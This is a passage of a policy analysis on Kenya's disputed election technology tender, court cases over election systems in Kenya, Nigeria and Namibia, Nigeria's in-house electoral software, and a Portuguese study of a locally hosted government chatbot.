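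The ban on joint ventures may matter more to Kenya's long-term dependence. A joint venture partner signs the contract and shares responsibility for the whole system, while a subcontractor does the work the main supplier assigns. A foreign company could spend much of a 40 per cent local share on transport, training venues and temporary staff without teaching any Kenyan engineer to run the matching software.

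By mid-November the commission had opened six bids, ranging from $11.5 million to $171.8 million, according to *Kenya Election Tender Bids Range to US$172M* (Diarra, 2026). The highest was about 15 times the lowest. Bidders who understand a job the same way seldom differ by that much, so some had probably priced a different amount of equipment or support.

Six bids also showed that several suppliers were interested, and Muturi used this to warn the commission against buying directly from one company (Gitonga, *Muturi warns IEBC against shortcuts in Sh22.3bn election technology tender*). The commission had done that in 2017, when it ran out of time. On 23 November, a court certified as urgent a petition against the tender and told the commission to respond (Gitonga, 2026, *Court certifies urgent petition challenging IEBC's Sh17.6b election tech tender*).

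### An award with two prices

The commission's choice of Miru became public at the end of November. Ethekon called a meeting to explain the selection, but too few people attended for a quorum, according to Gachane's *IEBC commissioners divided as Miru Systems wins election technology tender*. The Rio Times' *Kenya Poll Body Nears Kit Contract Award* (2026) reported that on 3 December the commission described the tender as at the award-letter stage.

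The price is unclear. Maraga's coalition says that Miru reportedly bid 14 billion shillings, while the award notices give 1.12 billion. allAfrica, which carried the coalition's statement, also gives about 10.37 billion for the bids by Smartmatic and Laxton. Press reports have given several other figures for the tender, which are easier to compare at 130 shillings to the dollar.

| Billion shillings | Million dollars | What the figure appears to be | Reported by |
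|---|---|---|---|
| 1.12 | 8.6 | Miru's price in the award notices | allAfrica |
| 1.5 | 11.5 | Lowest of the six bids | Diarra |
| 2.9 | 22.7 | Replacing 45,352 kits at 65,000 shillings each | The Star |
| 6.5 | 50 | Size of past contract that bidders had to show | Nation |
| 9.3 | 71.5 | Budget for replacement kits and spares | Obadha |
| 10.37 | 79.8 | Bids by Smartmatic and Laxton | allAfrica |
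| 14 | 107.7 | Miru's reported bid | allAfrica |
| 17.6 | 135.4 | Value of the tender in a November headline, with no clear origin | Gitonga |
| 22.3 | 171.8 | Highest of the six bids | Diarra |

Several outlets valued the tender at 6.5 billion shillings in August and September, a figure that probably comes from a misreading of the $50 million threshold. The 1.12 billion figure is harder to explain. It is below the lowest reported bid, and at the commission's estimate of 65,000 shillings per kit, it would buy about 17,000 kits, roughly a third of what the commission wants. Exchange rates cannot explain a more than twelvefold gap.

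It could be the value of a first order, since the commission told the review board that this was a framework contract. It could also be the price of one component, or a clerical error. The commission had not publicly explained the discrepancy by 6 December.

If the true price is 14 billion, and Smartmatic and Laxton each bid about 10.37 billion, the commission chose an offer about a third more expensive than either of their bids. That can be lawful, because the commission excludes bidders that fail a mandatory requirement before it compares prices. The coalition alleges that the commission disqualified rivals irregularly. It wants the evaluation minutes published, which would show which requirement each disqualified bidder failed and who made that decision.

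### What Maraga's coalition wants

In its 3 December statement, the coalition said it was preparing a petition to annul the award and accused the commission of ignoring its September complaint. It also alleged outside interference and undisclosed meetings between company representatives and government officials. allAfrica's report mentions no evidence for those meetings.

The coalition wants a new tender with at least 45 days for bidding and an independent technical review of the bids. The review would address the commission's weakness most directly, because engineers with no stake in the outcome could explain why the six prices differ so widely and judge whether the cheapest system would work across more than 46,000 polling stations. Suitable reviewers may be hard to find, because many people who know these systems well have worked for the companies that sell them.

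It also demands that local firms hold a 40 per cent share through joint ventures, which it says the law requires. The commission says its local content target serves the same purpose. If the aim is to learn how to run the system, the work that Kenyan engineers do is what matters, and neither percentage guarantees that they will work on the central software.

The coalition also demands a full data protection impact assessment, a study of what personal data a system collects, why, and what could go wrong. It says the commission has failed to publish one although the law requires it. The coalition objects in particular to a requirement that registration software record voters' level of education, which has nothing to do with their right to vote.

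The coalition also wants Miru or any other winner to place its full source code in irrevocable escrow in Kenya, open to independent auditors from the start of the project. Unlike ordinary escrow, this would let outsiders search for faults before the election. Auditors would also have to compile the code themselves and compare the result with the software on the kits, to confirm that the software came from the code they had read. However, a vendor may license its fingerprint-matching engine from another company and have no right to disclose that part.

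Maraga's group also wants a decentralised system. It fears that a planned central staging server at the national tallying centre would undermine the finality of results declared at polling stations and in constituencies. It has asked the commission to publish five planning documents, including its needs analysis, feasibility report and system design. These might also settle the argument about tailoring, since they should show whether the commission decided what it needed before it looked at vendors' products.

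Ethekon told senators that it would be premature to discuss a particular company while the process was still active (Thiong’o, *IEBC under pressure as opposition, civil society challenge Miru Systems tender*). Miru describes itself as a global leader in secure systems for the whole electoral cycle (Thiong’o, *What you need to know about Miru Systems*). The company does not appear to have replied publicly to the Kenyan allegations.

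### The position on 6 December 2026

The commission had chosen Miru, but no signed contract had been reported. Losing bidders had 14 days to seek a review. Kagonye reports in *Case seeks to block IEBC's Sh14bn Miru Systems tender* that a petitioner named Mudome was asking a court to order a new, competitive purchase. The coalition had threatened to sue, but no suit from it had been reported.

The schedule favours keeping the award, because the legal deadline for buying election technology, 120 days before the vote, falls on about 12 April 2027. If a judge ordered a new tender on 4 January, the commission would finish on 8 April, assuming it took two weeks to rewrite the documents, allowed bidders the 45 days the coalition wants, evaluated the bids in three weeks and waited 14 days for complaints. Another complaint to the review board would probably push the purchase past the deadline.

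Even if nothing disrupts the award, the commission has little time to introduce the new system. The Star (2021) reported that in 2017 the commission said a new system would take at least six months to implement and that the law required it to test and deploy election technology at least 60 days before polling day. By that estimate, it would have to sign with Miru by about 11 December. The commission has worked faster before, but Miru would still have to load about 20 million voters' records into an unfamiliar system and then test it.

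Signing a contract would not end the legal risk. For the 2017 election, the commission signed a ballot-paper contract on 30 November 2016, after the review board had dismissed a complaint. Two weeks later, the High Court ruled against the board's decision (Kenya Law, 2017). The commission tried again with a shortlist of 13 firms, but the board ended that process in May 2017, three months before the vote.

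### What the review board does not examine

Article 227 of Kenya's constitution requires public purchasing to be fair, equitable, transparent, competitive and cost-effective. In Galadirel's case, the board mostly considered whether every bidder could understand the rules and compete on equal terms. This scrutiny protected Kenya from some mistakes, including an unlawful guarantee and an unclear marking scheme. But a tender can be fair to six suppliers and still produce a system that the commission's staff can't run or inspect.

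The complainants are rival companies, which have little reason to challenge vendor lock-in because they would benefit from it if they won the contract. They will complain about a threshold that excludes them, but they have no interest in demanding that the winner hand over passwords, train its replacement or let auditors read its code. Citizens and groups such as Maraga's can raise those points in the High Court, though usually when the election is already close.

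The board found that the provisions on ownership of hardware and technology, which directly affect whether Kenya could change supplier, were unclear to bidders. It did not have to decide whether Kenya should own the software, or what the commission would need to operate it without the vendor. A judge assessing cost-effectiveness could also consider the cost of changing supplier, if someone presented an estimate of it.

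Dawan Africa wants the contract to include audit rights, training and a handover plan, and to specify where the data will be stored and who may see them. The commission has to settle these terms itself, and they belong in the tender document, because a losing firm could object if the commission rewrote the deal for the winner. After the award, the commission can still hire its own auditors, as it did in 2022, when separate firms examined the technology and the voter register. How much they can see will depend on the access the contract requires Miru to provide.

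## What courts could and could not find out about election systems

Judges hearing an election dispute can order the electoral commission to open its servers, a power that auditors and observers lack. Since 2017, courts in Kenya, Nigeria and Namibia have each had to judge election technology that depended partly on foreign companies. The courts learned less about the software than people following the cases probably assumed. Paper forms, missing records or the burden of proof usually decided the cases.

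### Who has to prove what

A candidate who challenges an election carries the burden of proof, which Kenyan judges divide into two parts. The legal burden, the duty to prove the case as a whole, stays with the challenger throughout. The evidential burden, the duty to answer the evidence produced so far, can move. In *Presidential Petition No. 1 of 2017* (2017), the Supreme Court of Kenya placed it on whichever side would lose if nobody offered any more evidence. Once a challenger has produced credible evidence that the commission broke the law, the commission must show that it complied or that the breach made no difference to the result.

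The challenger must also meet a standard of proof. An ordinary civil claim succeeds if it is more likely true than not, and a criminal charge needs proof beyond reasonable doubt. Kenyan judges apply a standard between the two to election petitions, reasoning that the whole electorate has a stake in the result. They apply the criminal standard when a petitioner accuses somebody of a crime.

These rules matter more when an election runs on computers, because the commission and its suppliers hold most of the evidence. If a candidate suspects that someone broke into a results server, the best evidence would be the server's logs, which automatically record who connected and when. If the candidate had to prove the break-in even when the commission had lost the logs, the commission could win because the evidence was missing. Courts deal with this through adverse inference, which allows judges to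 assume that evidence a party refuses to hand over would have hurt its case. A court can then settle the lawsuit without learning what was in the logs.

### Kenya 2017: the logs nobody could read

Kenya's electoral commission, the IEBC, declared that Uhuru Kenyatta had won the election of 8 August 2017 by about 1.4 million votes. Raila Odinga, the runner-up, petitioned the Supreme Court on 18 August, which had 14 days to decide. He claimed that someone had broken into the results system or used it improperly.

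On 25 August Odinga's side asked for access to staff and systems at Safran, the French supplier, along with the source code and forensic images of the verification kits. A forensic image is an exact copy of a device's storage, which lets an examiner look for altered files without touching the original. Odinga's lawyers said the inspection would take a few hours. Lawyers on the other side said meaningful access to the software would take at least three weeks, and a technology adviser to Kenyatta's party said the logs ran to about 100,000 pages.

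In *Odinga & another v Independent Electoral and Boundaries Commission & 2 others* (2017), the Supreme Court of Kenya on 28 August refused access to Safran because it was a French company and not a party to the case. The court also left the source code out of its order. It granted "read-only" access, so Odinga's and Kenyatta's experts could view and copy material but not change it. The order covered the logs of everyone who had accessed the servers, the location of each kit around election day, the certificates of penetration tests (in which hired specialists try to break into a system), and the commission's agreements with its technical partners. Each party could send two agents. Two independent experts, both university lecturers in information technology, were to help supervise the work and report by 5 p.m. the next day.

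The commission complied only in part. It handed over the partnership agreements but left out the list of APIs through which partners' programs exchanged data with its own. It supplied uncertified test documents instead of certified ones, and the locations of polling stations instead of the locations of the kits. It also refused to disclose its internal firewall settings, saying that this would make the system vulnerable, but the court's experts disagreed.

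The most serious gap was in the logs. The commission supplied them on a hard disk and would not say where they came from. A log copied to a disk is an ordinary file that anybody could have edited, so the experts thought the commission should have shown that the logs came from the servers, for instance by downloading them in front of Odinga's agents. Live access began at about 3.50 p.m. on 29 August, 70 minutes before the experts' deadline, and even then the agents could not open the logs.

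The judges drew an adverse inference. They accepted that either outsiders had got into the system and interfered with the data, the commission's own officials had interfered with it, or the commission had bungled the transmission and would not admit it. The court had no means of determining which had happened.

The court also had evidence that did not depend on the servers. Kenyan law required the commission to send each polling station's results form electronically to the constituency and national centres, and to publish the forms online. The chairman had declared the winner from the 290 constituency summaries alone. Four days later the commission admitted that it still lacked authentic forms from 5,015 polling stations, which accounted for up to 3.5 million votes. It blamed poor mobile coverage at about 11,000 stations. The judges answered that officers could have driven to a place with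 a signal within a few hours, and that the commission should have known long before where coverage was weak.

Some of the paper forms were also doubtful. Of the 290 constituency forms, 56 had no security features, although a commission official had sworn that every form had them. The form recording the national result had neither a watermark nor a serial number.

On 1 September the court annulled the election by four votes to two and ordered another within 60 days. The majority relied on the wording of Kenya's Elections Act, which they held allows a court to annul an election either because it broke constitutional principles or because irregularities affected the result. Odinga therefore did not have to prove that he had won, or that Kenyatta had not. The judges found no evidence of unlawful conduct in the voting or in the count at polling stations. They described a "systemic institutional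 problem", blamed no individual and left each side to pay its own costs.

The ruling established that the commission could not verify its own result when it announced it. It remained unknown whether anyone had altered votes. The ruling also did not give later challengers a right to see the servers. When other petitioners contested the repeat election that year, the court refused them server access and let each party send seven people to examine documents, according to Mwakilishi, a Kenyan news site.

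### Kenya 2022: a supervised inspection and a public portal

By 2022 Smartmatic had replaced Idemia, Safran's successor. The commission was publishing scans of the polling-station forms on a website, where anyone could download them and add up the results. The officer in charge of a station filled in the form by hand and photographed it with the kit. The kit converted the photo to a PDF, encrypted it and sent it over a private network to a server that accepted results only from registered kits, each tied to its station. A program there checked the form's security marks before publishing it.

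William Ruto won with 50.49 per cent of the vote to Odinga's 48.85. Odinga alleged that someone had held back about 11,000 forms and altered them before they reached the public. Other petitioners said the commission had given Smartmatic so much control that the commission's own staff could not see what the system was doing.

In *Presidential Election Petition Nos E002, E003 and E005 of 2022* (2022), the Supreme Court of Kenya allowed 48 hours for inspection, from 2 p.m. on 30 August. Its order gave the petitioners supervised access to the servers at the national tallying centre, the system's security policy, its lists of users and the commission's agreements with technical partners. The court also ordered a recount of ballot boxes from about fifteen named places. It refused requests for the kits themselves and for the original photographs of the forms. It also refused to order disclosure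 of the terms between Smartmatic and its local contractors, because none of those companies was a party to the case.

The inspection order covered only the results transmission servers. John Walubengo, a technology specialist whom the court had admitted as an independent adviser, explained that this was because the claims concerned polling-station forms. Agreements with outside companies also caused difficulty. In its final judgment, the court recommended that the commission keep its election servers separate from its administrative ones, so that judges could order forensic images in future without breaching those agreements. It is unclear how much of the difficulty came from confidentiality or intellectual-property terms in Smartmatic's contract, and how much from the commission's decision to keep different kinds of data on the same machines.

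In *Odinga & 16 others v Ruto & 10 others* (2022), the Supreme Court of Kenya unanimously upheld the presidential result. The commission had kept its servers available throughout the inspection and withheld only the identities of people who held administrator passwords, which the judges thought reasonable. The court's registrar, who supervised the inspection, reported no deleted files and no sign of a break-in.

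The paper evidence was stronger. The original forms matched the scans on the portal. According to Nation's *Judges*, the recount agreed with the forms in all but four of the stations checked, and one place on Odinga's list did not exist. It also reported that logs the petitioners had offered as proof of interference dated from 2017 and were not genuine. Odinga's side also produced forms that differed from the official ones, but two of his own lawyers had sworn to them, and none of the polling agents who had supposedly received them testified.

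On the voter register, by contrast, the petitioners did enough to shift the evidential burden. They said that the auditors KPMG had found 14 accounts that had nothing to do with registration but could change voters' records, and 11 generic accounts in the fingerprint-matching system, which do not show who used them. The commission conceded several gaps and said that it had reversed the questionable transfers of voters and suspended five employees. The judges accepted this, noting that nobody had offered contrary evidence.

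Kenya's constitution requires a voting system to be simple, and in 2017 the court said that the election commission must use systems "that the voter can understand". In 2022 it relaxed this standard, writing that such a system "cannot be expected to be a simple one in the ordinary sense" because it had to serve more than 22 million voters and keep intruders out. It also found that the commission could not reasonably be expected to build this technology itself, and that it had stayed in charge of what it bought.

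Two days of supervised access to a server would not be enough to show that a program contained no hidden function. The judges based much of what they said about the system's security on the commission's own account of its design, which the petitioners failed to rebut. The portal was more useful to the public, since a voter could compare a scan with the result announced at the polling station without understanding encryption. The Carter Center's *Kenya 2022 Elections Final Report* credited the portal with largely increasing confidence in the process.

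### Nigeria 2023: a promise to upload

Nigeria's electoral commission, INEC, had also promised to publish results on a public website. It developed the portal, IReV, largely in-house but ran it on computers rented from Amazon Web Services. Officials at 176,606 polling units were supposed to upload scans of their results sheets promptly after the vote on 25 February 2023. The scans took days or weeks to appear, according to allAfrica, and the commission blamed unforeseen system glitches. The two main losing candidates, Atiku Abubakar and Peter Obi, alleged fraud.

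Obi's lawyers thought Amazon could say whether there had been a glitch, and obtained a subpoena for the company. The Whistler's *Why Amazon Declined Subpoena To Testify In Peter Obi's Case Against INEC* reported that Amazon did not appear. Obi's party then called a cloud engineer, Claretta Ogar, who presented a report on the health of Amazon's servers. ICIR's *Tribunal admits evidence showing INEC server had no glitches on election day* described the report as coming from an Amazon employee. The report recorded no malfunction on 25 February that could have stopped the uploads. The court accepted it as evidence over objections from INEC and the winner, Bola Tinubu, according to AIT's *Court admits evidence showing INEC server had no glitches on election day*.

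The report was less damaging to INEC than the headlines suggested, because it covered the computers that INEC rented and not the program INEC ran on them. If that program had been looking for presidential results in the wrong folder, for example, uploads would have failed while every Amazon server worked normally. The same would have happened if an official had switched the uploads off. The report was therefore evidence against an Amazon outage, but it could not show whether the cause was a programming fault or sabotage. To find that out, the court needed the error messages from the officials' devices and the logs of INEC's program.

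The evidence also had little effect on the outcome. The Presidential Election Petition Court dismissed Obi's case on 6 September in *Obi v. I.N.E.C. (No. 1)* (2023), and the Supreme Court upheld Tinubu's victory on 26 October. By then the cause of the portal's failure hardly mattered in law. TheNigeriaLawyer, a legal news site, reported the Supreme Court's view that the portal is not a collation system, meaning that officials do not use it to add up the votes. They did that by hand from the paper sheets, so they could continue when the portal failed.

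The judges also held that a petitioner must prove that a breach of the rules substantially affected the result. Atiku had not produced original or duplicate results sheets that would have shown this. Nigerian courts presume that the declared result is correct, a point of law listed in *Atiku v INEC (No. 2)* (2023), so the case failed without INEC having to explain what had gone wrong.

Justice John Okoro, who gave the lead judgment, criticised the failure. Vanguard, a Nigerian newspaper, reported the court as saying that the failure had denied voters the chance to follow the process in real time and check the results. Channels TV's *IReV failure may reduce voters confidence says SCourt* (2023) quoted Okoro's warning that it might reduce public confidence. But the judges attached no penalty, so a commission that breaks such a promise has little to fear in court if its paper sheets survive.

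One fair defence of the ruling is that party agents can collect copies of the result sheets at each polling unit, so a candidate can total the votes from them without a website. This works only for parties with agents almost everywhere.

### Namibia 2020: machines without a paper trail

In 2014, Namibia became the first African country to introduce electronic voting machines. The machines stored votes electronically and produced no paper record that voters could check. The electoral law provided for a paper trail, but a former minister, Charles Namoloh, had decided not to implement it. Shortly before the election of 27 November 2019, the Electoral Tribunal dismissed a challenge to the machines (Ndeunyema, 2019, *Challenge to Electronic Voting Machines in Namibia's Elections Dismissed*). After the vote, the runner-up, Panduleni Itula, asked the Supreme Court to set the result aside.

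Theo Mujoro, the commission's chief electoral officer, said that it could produce a paper trail of the machines' results if a court ordered one, according to Beukes and Tlhage in *Last throw of the dice*. A printout made after the election would copy whatever was in the machine's memory, so if the software had recorded a vote for the wrong candidate, the printout would repeat the error. A voter who checked a paper slip on election day could notice such an error.

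On 5 February 2020, the court declared the use of voting machines without a paper trail unconstitutional. The judges said the missing trail had compromised the election's transparency and credibility, as the Namibian Sun's *Court scraps EVMs without trail* reported. But they let the result stand because Itula and the other applicants had not shown that the lack of a trail had harmed their right to vote. The Namibian's *Election survives EVM challenge* reports that the commission could use the machines after 21 March 2020 only if it added a verifiable paper record. The commission returned to paper ballots instead, starting with the regional and local elections that November.

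This ruling placed the challengers in an almost impossible position, because they had to prove how the lack of a record had harmed them when that record might have been their proof. The title of Ndeunyema's (2020) commentary, *Vote, But You Cannot Verify*, describes the difficulty. Some analysts thought Itula's 126-page affidavit offered too little evidence of manipulation, though it is hard to say what better evidence of a software fault he could have found with these machines.

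The judges could have followed the Kenyan court's 2017 reasoning and made the commission bear the consequences of keeping no record. That would have been fairer to Itula, but it would have invalidated every election held on those machines, even those with wide margins and no sign of cheating. The court's compromise protected voters at the next election, but it gave voters in 2019 only an acknowledgement that they had been right to worry.

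### Why a paper record can settle an argument about software

Namibia's machines lacked software independence, because a hidden fault could have changed the result without leaving evidence. Ronald Rivest and John Wack, the American specialists who introduced the term in 2006, also described a stronger version, in which officials can use the evidence to recover the correct result without holding the election again.

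Suppose 300 people at a polling station vote for candidate A and 200 for candidate B, but a faulty program moves 60 votes from A to B and reports 240 to 260. The total is still 500, so comparing it with the number of people who voted does not reveal the error. If the votes exist only in the machine's memory, every recount gives 240 to 260. If each voter marked a paper ballot, a hand count gives 300 to 200. The court then knows that the reported result is wrong and what the correct one is, although it may not know whether a bug, a hacker or an official caused the difference.

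The same check works for a results transmission system. Polling staff might write 300 votes to 200 on a form, which party agents copy and officials post online. If the server reports 240 to 260, anyone with a copy can see the discrepancy. If the figures agree, the server may still have security holes, but they have not changed this result. That is why the Kenyan judges could reach a firm conclusion in 2022 without reading any source code.

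How much paper a court has to check depends on the margin. Ruto was about 69,600 votes above the 50 per cent line that spared him a second round. Suppose cheats had switched 50 votes to him at each station they touched. They would have needed about 1,393 stations, or 3.0 per cent of the 46,231. If *f* is the share of stations with altered results, a random sample of *n* stations misses all of them with a probability of about

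(1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

| Stations checked at random | Chance of missing every altered station |
|---|---|
| 15 | 63% |
| 100 | 5% |
| 200 | 0.2% |

A recount at about fifteen places was weak evidence about the whole country, although the petitioners chose the places and had good reason to pick the most suspicious ones. The portal was a much better safeguard, since Odinga's agents could compare their own copies with the published scans for every station where they had been present.

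Paper records also have limits. Officials can fill in false forms or stuff a ballot box, and the results will still match at every stage up to the national count. A results form also cannot show whether the voter register was fraudulent or whether a verification kit wrongly turned people away. Checking paper also takes time. In 2017 the ballots existed, but more than 15 million people had voted, and the judges complained that 14 days was too short for exercises such as recounts.

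### Time, access and remedies compared

| Case | What the challenger had to show | What the court's experts or the parties saw | Time taken | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya 2017 | Credible evidence of a breach, which the commission then had to answer | Many forms and some documents, but no usable logs, in about a day | 14 days from the petition | Annulled, with a new election within 60 days |
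| Kenya 2022 | The same, but the challengers did not shift the burden on the results system | Results servers under supervision, original forms and some ballots, in 48 hours | 14-day limit | Upheld, with recommendations |
| Nigeria 2023 | That the failure to upload substantially affected the result | A report on the health of Amazon's servers | Eight months from the vote | Upheld |
| Namibia 2020 | That the missing paper trail harmed the right to vote | No independent record of the votes existed | Ten weeks from the vote | Upheld, but paperless machines barred from 21 March 2020 |

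What the judges could find out depended mainly on which records existed and who had to produce them, rather than on how much time they had. The Nigerian courts had eight months and never established why the uploads failed, whereas the Kenyan court needed two days in 2022 to confirm that the forms it checked matched the portal. A longer limit would still help where a court has to examine logs or count ballots, and the Kenyan court asked for one in both its judgments.

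The legal test mattered as much. If Kenya had required proof that the breaches changed the result, Odinga might well have lost in 2017, because he had no access to the logs and Kenyatta's lead was large. If Nigeria's parliament had written the duty to upload results into law as plainly as Kenya's had, Obi and Atiku would have had a stronger case than they did by relying on a promise in the commission's guidelines. They would still have had to show that the failure to upload affected the result.

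### The vendor outside the courtroom

These cases partly support the complaint that courts punish the public body while the foreign company stays out of reach. The judges annulled Kenya's 2017 election without hearing from Safran, though Odinga alleged that the commission had let the company host the election servers in France against the advice of Kenya's communications regulator. In 2022, the court would not order disclosure of Smartmatic's dealings with its local contractors. Amazon apparently ignored a Nigerian subpoena without consequences. A court normally needs help from foreign judges to enforce an order against a company abroad, which could take months. Petitioners might try to make the vendor a party, but notifying it abroad and hearing its defence could use up the 14 days Kenya allows for the case.

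Yet in both years the Kenyan judges did order the commission to produce its agreements with its technical partners and details of the partners' access, which they could do because the commission held those documents. A commission can therefore use the purchase contract to make more evidence available to courts. It can require the supplier to keep complete logs on a server in the country that the commission controls, and to send an engineer to testify within a day or two of a summons. It can also exempt court-ordered inspections from the confidentiality clauses. A judge could then get the evidence without going through a foreign court.

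Adverse inference gives the commission a reason to insist on these terms, since it may lose the case if a record is missing. But this pressure is limited, because in 2017 the public paid for the second election and no official was held responsible. The 60-day limit also left no time to change supplier, so the annulment made the commission depend even more on its existing one.

The inference becomes risky when the vendor withholds the records. In 2017 the commission refused to hand over its own logs, so the judges did not have to decide who should bear the consequences if a vendor refused. Judges in such a case could blame the commission for signing a contract that allowed the refusal. But a company in a payment dispute could then threaten to get an election annulled by withholding the logs, and Idemia had already withheld Kenya's voter data in 2022 while claiming unpaid bills.

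A financial guarantee would put some of that risk back on the company. Kenya already requires one from the winner of a large tender, which would include Miru. The contract could let the commission claim the money if the supplier failed to obey a court's order for records by a fixed hour, even if the supplier had unpaid invoices. The guarantee would have to come from a bank in Kenya so that the commission could collect it without suing abroad.

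## Whether a state can build or host its own

Governments now deciding whether to build their own AI face the same choice that electoral commissions face with election software. A commission that writes its own software doesn't have to ask a foreign company for its logs. Nigeria's commission, INEC, has done more of this than Ghana's or Kenya's, and its 2023 election shows both the benefits and what can still go wrong.

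### What Nigeria designed and what it bought

INEC began designing its own equipment after years of disappointment with earlier machines. The fingerprint registration kits it adopted in 2010 were bulky, slow and prone to breakdowns, according to INEC's *Innovations in Electoral Technology* (2025), a history of the commission's systems. In 2021 INEC's engineers designed a replacement, a customised Android tablet that captures fingerprints and faces.

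INEC had similar trouble at the polls with the card readers it introduced in 2015, which checked only fingerprints and often failed in rural areas, where many voters' prints had worn away. The next device, the Bimodal Voter Accreditation System (BVAS), therefore checks faces as well. Officials also use it to scan the results sheet and send it to the public portal, IReV, which grew out of two internal systems that INEC had used to follow the count.

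The BVAS tablets came from China. The Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay identified the manufacturer as Shenzhen Emperor Technology, which supplied INEC with the tablets and with engineers. After the election, police in Abuja arrested and then released some of the company's staff, whom people had mistaken for agents manipulating a BVAS machine.

| System | INEC's part | Outside part |
|---|---|---|
| Registration tablet | Its engineers designed the device, and its IT department maintains it | Android, Google's operating system |
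| BVAS | Its IT department configures and updates the devices and helps train officials | Tablets and engineering services from Shenzhen Emperor Technology |
| IReV | Its staff developed most of the portal and run it | Computers rented from Amazon for the 2023 election |
| Two staffing systems developed in 2024 | Its operations department runs them | Development shared with DAI, an American contractor |

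INEC budgeted 105.25 billion naira for 200,000 BVAS devices, or about $1,140 each at the exchange rate BusinessDay used. The newspaper found the tablet on Amazon under another name for $795, so the budget was about 44 per cent above the retail price. It could not establish what INEC paid, and the budget may have covered software and delivery too. BusinessDay also found no tender information on INEC's website, so having its own engineers had not made the commission's purchasing more open.

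### What went wrong with the portal in 2023

The Nigerian courts never learned why the presidential results had failed to upload. INEC explained the failure in February 2024, four months after the Supreme Court closed the case, in its *Report of the 2023 General Election* (2024).

According to the extracts in TheCable's *‘HTTP server error’*, the commission had set up 470 contests in its database, with one for the presidency, 109 for the Senate and 360 for the House of Representatives. When a results sheet arrived, the program looked up the state that the contest belonged to and built a folder for it, according to the passage quoted in TheWill's *INEC Report Explains Why IReV Failed To Upload 2023 Presidential Election Results*. Every Senate and House seat belongs to a state, but the presidency doesn't, so the program returned an error for the presidential sheets.

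This account comes from the body that made the mistake, but it fits the evidence that Amazon's servers were working normally. It also suggests a gap in testing. INEC first used the portal in a state by-election in August 2020, then in other local and state contests, each of which belonged to a single state. The portal was first used for a presidential election in February 2023. A trial upload of one presidential sheet, using the real settings, would probably have exposed the fault.

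BusinessDay reported that INEC's staff found the error and wrote the fix themselves. A commission that had bought the portal would have had to call the vendor on election night. Still, the fix didn't clear the problem at once. A backlog slowed the uploads, and some officers had already switched off their devices (Ugo, 2024, *INEC Explains IReV Failure During Presidential Elections*). Only 73 per cent of polling-unit results were online when the observer group Yiaga Africa issued its statement on the election.

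In-house development gave INEC people who could repair the system, but it also removed a safeguard. A commission that buys software can refuse to accept it until it passes a test. INEC's IT department develops, deploys and maintains its main systems, and no contract requires an acceptance test. A home-built system therefore needs an outside tester at least as much as an imported one.

A state that builds or hosts its own system may also need outsiders to record how well it worked. Nigeria's electoral commission, INEC, writes in its 2025 book that parties and citizens could follow the 2023 count "in real time across all polling units nationwide", but its 2024 report describes how the most important uploads failed.

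### Preparing for 2027

INEC held a formal review in July and August 2023, and its *Review of the 2023 General Election* (2024) sorts the recommendations by who must carry them out. The commission also says, in a passage Channels TV quoted, that it now makes additional quality checks before every election, on top of end-to-end tests of the upload process.

INEC has also developed several new systems. One is an internal archive of scanned results sheets, which should make it easier to find documents for court cases. Two others recruit and assign temporary officials. Another uses keyword filters to search news sites and social media for false claims about elections. The AI in INEC's systems is mostly the familiar software that matches faces and fingerprints.

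Distrust has outlasted these changes. Techeconomy's *Blockchain Over BVAS?* (2026) describes "a crisis of confidence" and reports a proposal from a blockchain trade group to store results on a ledger that nobody can secretly alter. The ledger would protect a results sheet after it arrived, but in 2023 the presidential sheets were not getting through. It also wouldn't make officials use the equipment. After three states elected governors in November 2023, Biometric Update reported allegations that officials had skipped the biometric checks.

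### Lending equipment between commissions

Countries might also reduce their dependence on vendors by sharing equipment. INEC planned to use 11,355 BVAS devices for those state elections, under 6 per cent of the 200,000 it had acquired. Most of its devices sit idle between general elections, while other countries buy thousands of kits for a single day.

In the documented cases, African election commissions have shared little equipment. Kenya's commission considered leasing kits from other African commissions in 2017 but bought its own instead. INEC says it aims to "share experiences" with other commissions, which means advice more than equipment.

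Countries have good reasons to be cautious about lending the devices themselves. The borrower would have to load its own register, perhaps from a database that stores fingerprints in another format, and might need help from the lender's supplier. The lender would want to remove its voters' data from the tablets first, and would need every device back in working order before its next election. If the two countries' elections fall close together, a court-ordered repeat vote in one could leave the other without equipment.

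Software and people are easier to share. A commission that wrote its own results portal can give a copy to a neighbouring country without buying more licences, provided it has the rights to all the parts. This is an advantage of INEC's in-house work over a purchased system, because a vendor's contract would normally forbid the buyer to pass the software on. An engineer who spent February 2023 repairing IReV would also be a useful adviser to a country about to launch its first portal.

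### A locally run chatbot in Portugal

A well-documented test of self-reliance in public-sector AI comes from Lisbon. Since January 2025, Portugal's government portal, gov.pt, has offered a chatbot, provided by a large technology company, that answers questions about more than 2,300 public services, from passports to pensions. In *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable*, Branco, Gomes and colleagues (2026) built an alternative that runs on local computers and compared the two.

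Their system first searches the portal for page titles related to the user's question, and the AI model uses those titles to decide whether the question concerns public services. If it does, the system retrieves up to three relevant pages, and the model writes an answer from them. With this technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, officials can update the answers by editing a web page, without retraining the model.

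The researchers tried open-weight models with 8 billion to 70 billion parameters (weights). Two were versions of Gervásio, which their group had made by further training Meta's Llama models on Portuguese text. The researchers wrote 146 questions, including 21 that the chatbot should decline, and a longer, chattier version of each. Another AI model then scored every answer from 0 to 5 by how closely its meaning matched a correct answer taken from the portal.

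| System | Short questions | Longer questions | Improper requests declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gervásio 70B with retrieval | 4.14 | 3.97 | 98% |
| Commercial gov.pt chatbot | 4.02 | 4.01 | 100% |
| Gervásio 70B without retrieval | 3.53 | 3.55 | 87% |
| Gervásio 8B with retrieval | 2.84 | 2.70 | 97% |

The two leading systems perform almost equally well. The local one gave no answer to 6 per cent of the questions it should have answered, because it wrongly classified them as outside its subject. This is irritating, but a citizen can still ring an office, whereas a wrong answer may cause them to miss a deadline.

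The scores may be a little high because the judge was Llama 3.3 70B, the model from which the researchers had made the larger Gervásio, and it might rate answers in a familiar style more highly. But it gave its own unaided answers only 3.29 on the short questions, so any bias was probably small. The study also used written questions with known answers and did not measure whether people managed to register a birth or claim a pension.

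### Whether the result would travel

Branco and colleagues conclude that governments worldwide could adopt the same approach. The technical part of that claim is fairly convincing, but the project had much more favourable conditions than most low-capacity states can offer. The team specialises in Portuguese language technology and already had its own language models and search tool. It partnered with the state's digital agency and had Portuguese and European funding. The system also needed material to retrieve, and the government had already described its services on some 2,300 orderly web pages.

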